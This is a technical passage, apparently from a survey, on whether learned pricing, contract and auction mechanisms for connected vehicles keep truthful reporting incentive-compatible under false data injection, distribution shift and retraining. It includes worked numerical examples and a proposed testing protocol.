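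A malicious vehicle may corrupt a learner's data to disrupt the service rather than to raise its own pay. Talpur and Gurusamy (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework in Internet of Vehicles*, studied a DRL system that decides which edge servers should run services for passing vehicles. The system learns from the delays that vehicles report. In simulations based on the movements of 500 San Francisco taxis, it revised its choices 87 times on average when all reports were honest. When half the vehicles' reports were false, it revised them only once or twice, because nothing in the data indicated a problem. The platform can measure delays itself, so random checks would work here as they would for ratings.

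*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2026) trains an attacker and a detector against each other. The attacker feeds false travel times to a navigation service to make everyone's journeys longer. The detector monitors the reported times and decides when to raise an alarm, which blocks further false data. It is penalized for false alarms, so it can't simply raise one whenever traffic looks unusual.

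In each round of training, DRL looks for the best reply to the opponent's current mix of strategies, and the program adds that reply to the collection and calculates a new equilibrium. At an exact equilibrium, the detector's strategy would limit total travel time even under the worst attack. Eghtesad and colleagues report that their policies came close to equilibrium and that both the attacker and the detector significantly outperformed simpler alternatives. In the model, blocking the false data always works once the detector catches an attack, but a real service would first have to find out which sources to distrust.

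The game is zero-sum, so the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. The same kind of training could search for lies that profit a vehicle under a learned price, but the limit on the worst case would not hold there, because a selfish vehicle and the platform can both gain from a sale.

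## Whether learned incentives stay stable as traffic, data and models change

A learned price or menu can stop making honesty the most rewarding choice for vehicles, even if nobody attacks it. This may happen when fuel prices rise, fog blurs cameras, a new taxi fleet arrives or the platform retrains its network. In a table in their survey of trust systems, Xu and colleagues warn that shifting data and model updates can destabilise learned incentives.

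They cite no experiment for that entry. They list many schemes that combine DRL with auctions, contracts and Stackelberg games, but report no test in which conditions changed after training. The closest scheme on the list is Wu, Guo and colleagues' auction for a periodically changing set of clients, and the survey gives no results for it. The same table also lists slow adaptation to change as a possible weakness of fixed models, so it doesn't show that a platform would be safer without learning.

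### Four meanings of "stable"

| Meaning | How to check it | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Training settles | See whether rewards and actions stop changing in practice runs | The price keeps swinging between 5 and 9 cents |
| The equilibrium survives small shocks | Change one cost slightly and see whether prices and replies settle again nearby | One busy evening starts a rise in prices that never stops |
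| Honesty remains best | Measure the deviation gain after the change | Efficient vehicles start to pose as costly ones |
| Service holds through an update | Track coverage, payments and delays while the platform replaces its model | The new model turns away half the usual vehicles for a day |

A flat reward curve shows that training has settled, but not that participants have reason to report honestly. In Lotfi and colleagues' system, the reward levelled off while some devices still preferred contract items meant for others. Conversely, if a platform picks a new price at random every minute, the price never settles, but a vehicle that can't influence it has no reason to misstate its cost.

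### How a fixed menu fails

Designs without any learning can fail too. The best menu for two types of vehicle offered 5/9 dollar for footage of quality 1 and 1/9 dollar for quality 1/3. An efficient vehicle, with a cost parameter of $\theta = 1$, made 1/18 dollar on either item. Suppose dearer electricity raises its cost parameter to 1.2. Its profits become

$$\tfrac{5}{9} - \tfrac{1.2}{2} = -0.044 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac{1}{9} - \tfrac{1.2}{18} = 0.044.$$

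The vehicle switches to the smaller item, which halves the platform's profit on it.

A much smaller rise would have the same effect. The large item's advantage over the small one is $\tfrac{4}{9}(1-\theta)$ dollars, which is zero at $\theta = 1$ and negative for any higher cost, so the best menu leaves no margin for error.

Every vehicle now takes the small item, so a platform that infers costs from choices wrongly concludes that every vehicle has high costs ($\theta = 2$). If it then optimises its menu for those costs, it offers a single item, quality 1/2 for 25 cents. Every vehicle accepts, which seems to confirm the inference. The platform makes 25 cents per vehicle, although the best menu for the true costs would earn 29.8 cents.

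A platform can build in protection beforehand, at some cost to its profit. The table gives its average profit per vehicle under four menus, with half the vehicles always at $\theta = 2$.

| Menu | Profit if the efficient cost stays at 1 (cents) | Profit if it rises to 1.2 (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Original two items | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| Payment for quality 1 raised from 55.6 to 64.4 cents | 28.9 | 28.9 |
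| Third item added: quality 1/2 for 19.4 cents, with quality 1 at 56.9 | 32.6 | 26.4 |
| Two items designed for a cost of 1.2 | 29.8 | 29.8 |

Raising the payment for the large item is worthwhile only if the chance of a cost rise exceeds 40%. Adding a third item is worthwhile when that chance exceeds about 14%, because a vehicle whose cost has risen can then switch to an item that suits it. The vehicle's choice still reveals its cost, though the platform loses some profit.

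Changes in vehicles' costs threaten honest reporting mainly when the rule depends on a guess about those costs. In an exact VCG auction, each vehicle does best by bidding truthfully whatever the distribution of costs, so a change in that distribution alters the payments but gives no vehicle a reason to lie.

### Margins in payments for observations

Payments for observations are more fragile, because they depend on what one vehicle expects another to report. Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, analyse this for workers who label images. Their example carries over to two cameras that report whether a road is wet or dry, when both are equally likely. Each camera is right with probability $a$, and looking costs 0.1 cents. Each vehicle receives $\kappa$ cents if the reports agree and pays $\kappa$ if they differ. An honest vehicle then expects to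 receive

$$\kappa(2a-1)^2.$$

With $a = 0.9$, the expected payment is $0.64\kappa$, so the smallest $\kappa$ that covers the cost of looking is $5/32$, or about 0.16 cents. If fog lowers the accuracy to 0.8, the expected payment falls to 0.056 cents and no longer covers that cost. With $\kappa = 1$, vehicles would keep reporting honestly until accuracy fell to about 0.66, but in clear weather the platform would pay more than six times the cost of looking. To keep reports honest only down to an accuracy of 0.8, the platform needs $\kappa = 0.28$, which costs 78% more than the minimum in clear weather.

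Han and colleagues also prove a general bound. Suppose that under the platform's estimates, every constraint holds with a margin of $\delta$, and no payment or charge exceeds $\kappa$. Honesty then survives if the true probabilities differ from the estimates by at most

$$\frac{\delta}{2\kappa}$$

in total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 1$, the probabilities can shift by 5 percentage points. Larger margins also require larger payments, so the protection grows ever more slowly.

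The adaptive scheme first checks reports against verified answers, then switches to comparing reports with one another once its estimates are good enough. It runs in periods, each twice as long as the one before, and updates its estimates and shrinks the margin at the start of each. With high probability, reports stay truthful throughout, and the total overpayment grows only with the square root of the number of rounds.

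The proof assumes that the probabilities never change and that workers care only about the current round. If the probabilities do change, the scheme becomes more vulnerable the longer it runs, because its margin shrinks and the wait between updates grows. Sudden fog would therefore do more damage after a year than in the first month.

### What happens to a trained network

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that the revenue and incentive properties of a learned auction can degrade sharply if the population of bidders, the correlations between them or the range of their values changes. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) measured such an effect in *Regularized Proportional Fairness Mechanism for Resource Allocation Without Money*. Their network, RPF-Net, divides resources such as processor time, without payments, among users who may misstate their needs.

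They trained one version of the network on truthful reports, one on reports with random errors, and one on reports from users who had lied to exploit an older allocation rule. They then tested each version on the true population, with two users and two resources. They searched for the best lie as Dütting and colleagues did.

| Allocation rule | Average deviation gain |
|---|---|
| Standard proportional fairness, no learning | 0.00370 |
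| RPF-Net trained on truthful reports | 0.00040 |
| RPF-Net trained on reports with random errors | 0.00053 |
| RPF-Net trained on strategic lies | 0.00074 |

Bad training data raised the deviation gain by up to 85%, but the gain was still a fifth of that under the unlearned rule, and welfare hardly fell. This suggests that learned incentives don't collapse as soon as the data differ from the training set.

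Zeng and colleagues also prove that the average gain can rise by at most $2M\bar v\bar x$ times the total variation distance between the training and true populations, where $M$ is the number of resources and $\bar v$ and $\bar x$ are the largest possible value and demand. In their experiment, a distance of 0.1 would allow a gain of 0.4, about a thousand times what they measured, so the bound is too loose to reassure a platform operator. The experiment also compares fixed populations rather than following a network through a change.

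No study of vehicles from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured deviation gain before and after a change in traffic. Li, Chen and colleagues tested their learned prices for idle processors in changing networks, but they reported convergence and performance, not whether honesty remained the best strategy. The survey's warning is plausible but untested for vehicles.

### Regret when the best policy keeps moving

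Dynamic regret measures how well a learner keeps up with changing conditions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines it as the loss compared with the best policy at each moment. Ordinary regret compares the learner with the best single policy over the whole period, which is too easy a standard when conditions change.

In the Stackelberg example, the best price was 1 cent when the vehicle's cost parameter was 1, and 2 cents when it was 8. Suppose the parameter is 1 for 50 days and 8 for the next 50. Of the two prices, 1 cent earns more over the 100 days, so a platform that keeps the price at 1 cent has no ordinary regret. Its dynamic regret is 10.5 cents, because it earns 0.21 cents less than it could on each of the last 50 days.

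No learner can keep up with unlimited change, so guarantees depend on a variation budget, the total change in rewards and in the probabilities of moving between states. One jump of 0.5 adds as much to this total as 50 steps of 0.01. *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) describes the measure's main advantage as covering both slow drift and sudden breaks.

*Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) gives a learner that uses only a sliding window of recent data. A long window averages out noise, while a short one discards outdated data sooner. Ignoring logarithms, its dynamic regret over $T$ steps is at most of order

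$$D\,B^{1/4}\,S^{2/3}A^{1/2}\,T^{3/4},$$

where $B$ is the variation budget, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $D$ a measure of how long it takes to get from one state to another. A second version achieves the same rate without knowing $B$, by learning which window works best.

If conditions change only a few times, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. If they change at a constant rate, $B$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the bound on the average loss never shrinks. Even for a small problem with 100 traffic states, 17 prices, a budget of 1 and $D = 1$, the bound falls to 0.1 only after about 600 billion steps, ignoring constants. The bound describes the worst case, and a real learner may do far better, but a road operator can't rely on that.

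Forgetting old data can also increase the learner's regret, because with few recent observations it may consider models in which some states take extremely long to reach. The paper deliberately widens the margins of error so that the learner also considers models in which those states are easier to reach.

All of these results concern the platform's reward. A learner could follow every change in revenue closely and still leave vehicles a profitable lie.

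### When a new rule changes the data

Besides these outside changes, the platform itself changes what vehicles report when it changes its payments, and it then retrains on those reports. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study models that influence the data they predict. They call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use returns the same model.

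Suppose every vehicle has a true cost of 2 cents but reports a cost of 2 cents plus a fraction $L$ of the latest price. After each round, the platform sets its price to the average reported cost.

| Retraining | Price if L = 0.5 | Price if L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 4.40 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 7.28 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 10.74 |
| 4 | 3.88 | 14.88 |

With $L = 0.5$, each retraining halves the distance to the stable price of 4 cents. With $L = 1.2$, the price rises without limit. In general, retraining converges if

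$$\rho = \frac{L\beta}{\alpha} < 1.$$

Here $L$ measures how far the data move when the model's parameters change by one unit. $\beta$ is an upper bound on how fast the slope of the loss changes with the data and the parameters, and $\alpha$ is the loss's minimum curvature, which must be positive (strong convexity). Each retraining then reduces the distance to the stable model to at most $\rho$ times its previous value. In the example, $\alpha = \beta = 1$, so $\rho = L$.

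A stable price need not make vehicles report honestly. At 4 cents, the platform has no reason to change its price, yet every vehicle overstates its cost by 2 cents. A stable model also need not be the best one for the platform. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the best model corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the platform anticipates how its model will change the data, while a stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, in which the platform only responds to the current data. A platform that only retrains may therefore give up its advantage as leader.

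Anagnostides and colleagues also proved that almost as soon as $\rho$ exceeds 1, finding even an approximately stable model becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no fast method is known. This holds even for a simple squared loss and data that respond linearly, so a cleverer retraining schedule won't solve the problem in general. A platform could increase $\alpha$ by penalizing large parameters, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can remove the meaningful equilibria.

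Data that vehicles can't influence help more. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if a fixed share of the data doesn't respond to the model, $\rho$ shrinks by that share. Suppose 40% of the platform's cost figures come from an independent survey of electricity prices and give the true cost of 2 cents. In the case with $L = 1.2$, $\rho$ falls to 0.72 and the price settles, but at about 7.1 cents.

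Newer results for limited data require the same conditions. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) retrains on finite samples and averages only the later models, because the early ones depend on the starting point. Its proof for continuous parameters requires $\rho < 1$ and strong convexity. The waiting period before averaging grows with $1/(1-\rho)$, so raising $\rho$ from $0.5$ to $0.95$ makes it ten times as long.

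### Where deep networks break the assumptions

A deep network doesn't meet the conditions for these guarantees. Swapping two neurons with their connections leaves its output unchanged but gives different weights, so its loss usually has many equally low points and isn't strongly convex. A tiny change in the weights can also make a different vehicle win an auction, or push a vehicle below the score it needs to take part. The vehicles' responses may then jump, which makes $L$ very large. The basic proof also assumes that each retraining finds the exact minimum, but ordinary training stops near a low point.

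The bounds on dynamic regret have similar limits. The sliding-window result covers only finite sets of states and actions. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning under General Function Approximation* (2023) extends the theory to broader classes of models, but its algorithm uses information about how much conditions change locally, and it leaves the full analysis of a version without that information to future work. The platform therefore has to test whether a deep network will be stable, although these limits don't prove that it will be unstable.

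### Letting vehicles adapt faster than the platform

Vehicles need time to respond to a new price. Suppose a vehicle with a cost parameter of 1 closes half the gap to its best quality in each round. When the price rises from 1 cent to 2, its quality goes from 1 to 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2. A platform that measures quality after one round gets 1.5 and calculates a cost parameter of $2/1.5 = 1.33$. After five rounds it measures 1.97 and calculates 1.02, close to the true value.

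*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) states this as a condition on learning rates, requiring the leader's steps to become vanishingly small relative to the follower's. The leader's choice then stays nearly fixed while the follower adapts, so the leader is effectively learning against a follower that has already settled.

The platform has to change its incentives more slowly than drivers adjust, but fast enough to keep up with traffic. It can't do both if traffic changes every hour and drivers take a week to adjust. It could instead learn a rule that changes slowly but takes fast-changing conditions as inputs, such as "pay 3 cents more in fog". Drivers can get used to that rule even though the payment changes daily. But this method fails for changes that the inputs don't capture, such as a new model of car with cheaper sensors.

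### Contracts that change during training

A platform can also rewrite a contract when conditions change. Tan, Tang and Yu (2025), in *A Renegotiable contract-theoretic incentive mechanism for Federated learning*, start with a menu designed as if all device types were equally common. After some rounds of training, the platform uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that each device belongs to each type, then drafts a new contract. This replaces the old contract only if both sides agree. On three standard datasets, utility rose by up to 45.76% on average according to the paper's abstract, and by up to 32% according to its introduction.

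The proof that devices choose honestly treats each contract separately, so it doesn't cover a device that expects to renegotiate. Suppose a vehicle takes the small item in the two-type menu, and the platform concludes that it is costly. Both sides can then agree to a larger job, quality 1/2 for 25 cents, which raises the platform's profit from 22.2 to 25 cents and still covers a costly vehicle's cost. An efficient vehicle that foresees this can make 5.6 cents on the small item and then 12.5 cents on the larger job, compared with 11.1 cents in total from choosing honestly both times. Requiring both sides to agree protects vehicles from worse terms, but an efficient vehicle can still gain by posing as costly.

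Some changes are predictable. In federated learning, poor data in the first rounds can do lasting damage to the shared model, whatever vehicles contribute later. *Carpe Diem* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) designs contracts that pay more for joining early and working hard at the start. In tests on photographs and clothing images, training needed up to 47.6% fewer devices and converged up to 300% faster than with other incentive schemes, with competitive accuracy. A contract that ignores timing spends too much of its budget on rounds that matter less. But the design depends on knowing when this critical period occurs, and it isn't clear whether an abrupt change in the data starts a new one.

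The incentive to be honest can also weaken as training continues. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) considers participants that distort the updates they send. In an earlier scheme, according to the paper, the limit on what a participant can gain by distorting its updates grows with every step until it no longer ensures honesty. The paper's own payment rule keeps this gain below a fixed limit while the model still converges to the right answer, but a lower limit requires larger payments from participants. The proofs cover only convex losses, which excludes deep networks.

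### Detectors that meet new attacks

The fine needed to deter lying depends on how often lies are caught, which can change as attackers change their methods. Suppose a platform audits 10% of reports and a vehicle gains 6 cents by inventing an ice warning. If the detector catches 90% of audited lies, the fine must be about 67 cents. If a new kind of lie halves that rate, the fine must double to about 133 cents, and lying becomes profitable if the platform keeps the old fine.

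*Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (Sedar, Kalalas and colleagues, 2024) aims to shorten the time a detector needs to adapt to unfamiliar misbehaviour. Each roadside unit trains its own detector by deep reinforcement learning, and a unit that meets unfamiliar misbehaviour can start from what other units have learned. Because attackers may have corrupted some units' training data, for instance by swapping the labels "honest" and "misbehaving", the receiving unit first scores each source's trustworthiness and copies only from the trustworthy ones.

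On an open-source dataset, this significantly reduced training time and detected more misbehaviour than training from scratch, including attacks that the receiving unit had not seen before or could only partly observe. The result covers only detection, because vehicles in a fixed dataset can't respond to a better detector by lying less or differently.

### Choosing a remedy

Retraining can correct for drift only if the data reveal the new conditions. When all vehicles take the small item, the platform can't tell from their choices that the efficient cost has risen to 1.2. It could offer a few randomly chosen vehicles 65 cents for quality 1 instead of 55.6. Those with a cost of up to about 1.21 would accept, which would reveal the mistake. For event reports, the platform can get such data by verifying a small share of answers.

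Xu and colleagues suggest meta-learning, which trains a model on many varied tasks so that it needs little data to adapt to a new one. They also suggest tests that combine simulation and physical vehicles. A network trained on rain, roadworks and football crowds may well adapt quickly to a marathon. It may do worse when a whole fleet changes its bidding software, because its training didn't include such changes. Fast adaptation also lets manipulators benefit sooner.

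Anagnostides and colleagues describe "lazy" deployment, in which the platform makes several training updates before it releases a new model. This gives vehicles time to respond and weakens the incentive to manipulate later prices, but a bad rule stays in force until the next release. A platform could update prices slowly and still keep an emergency procedure for sudden breaks.

Constraints on payments protect honesty more directly. A formula can set the payments, as in Wen and colleagues' contracts, with enough types listed to cover the costs the platform expects over the next few months. A vehicle whose cost changes within that range can then choose another item, and the network doesn't need retraining. After a shift, the network may choose tasks that lose the platform money, but vehicles still can't gain by lying if the tasks are in the right order.

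The last defence is to fall back on a fixed rule, such as a fixed price or an exact VCG auction, whose guarantee of truthful cost reports doesn't depend on the data. Han and colleagues make the same point about second-price auctions, where truthful bidding stays best even if the reserve price is wrong. For reports of ice, the equivalent is a fixed schedule of audits and fines. Last year's optimal menu is a poor fallback, since it has no slack either. The platform also has to decide what triggers the fallback. If vehicles earn more under the fixed rule and can set off the trigger with false reports, they have a new reason to lie.

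### A test for honesty through a shift

A direct test would track the deviation gain over time. For a rule in force at time $t$, let

$$G_t = \max_{c,\,\hat c}\,\big[u_t(\hat c; c) - u_t(c; c)\big],$$

the most that a vehicle of any type can gain by misstating its cost. For the original two-item menu, if each type's honest choice is the item meant for it, $G_t$ is zero before the efficient cost rises. It is 8.9 cents afterwards and returns to zero when the platform issues a correct new menu. A researcher could run the test as follows:

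1. **Choose the shifts before training.** Raise costs by 20%, lower camera accuracy from 90% to 80%, replace a third of the vehicles, or introduce a new kind of false report. Run each shift once as a sudden jump and once as a gradual change of the same total size.
2. **Save the platform's rule at several points:** just before the shift, just after it, at each update during retraining, and after training has settled again.
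3. **Search for the best lie at each point.** For a menu, compare every item. For an auction or a price, train a new vehicle to maximise its own profit while the others are honest, and compare it with an honest vehicle in the same simulated traffic.
4. **Let one vehicle plan across the whole shift** while the platform keeps learning. This can reveal lies that lose money today but improve later terms, which a search at a single point would miss.
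5. **Repeat the test for event reports.** Give the vehicle the option of inventing or hiding ice, and include what it would gain from an empty road.
6. **Compare the learned rule with simple alternatives:** the same network without retraining, an optimal fixed menu, a fixed price, an exact VCG auction, and a rule that knows the new conditions immediately.

The results should include the average and largest gain from misreporting across types, how long the largest gain stays above a preset level (such as half a cent), and the share of honest vehicles that lose money. The platform's profit and the number of roads without coverage would show whether the service kept working. The researcher should repeat each search from several starting points before trusting a low gain.
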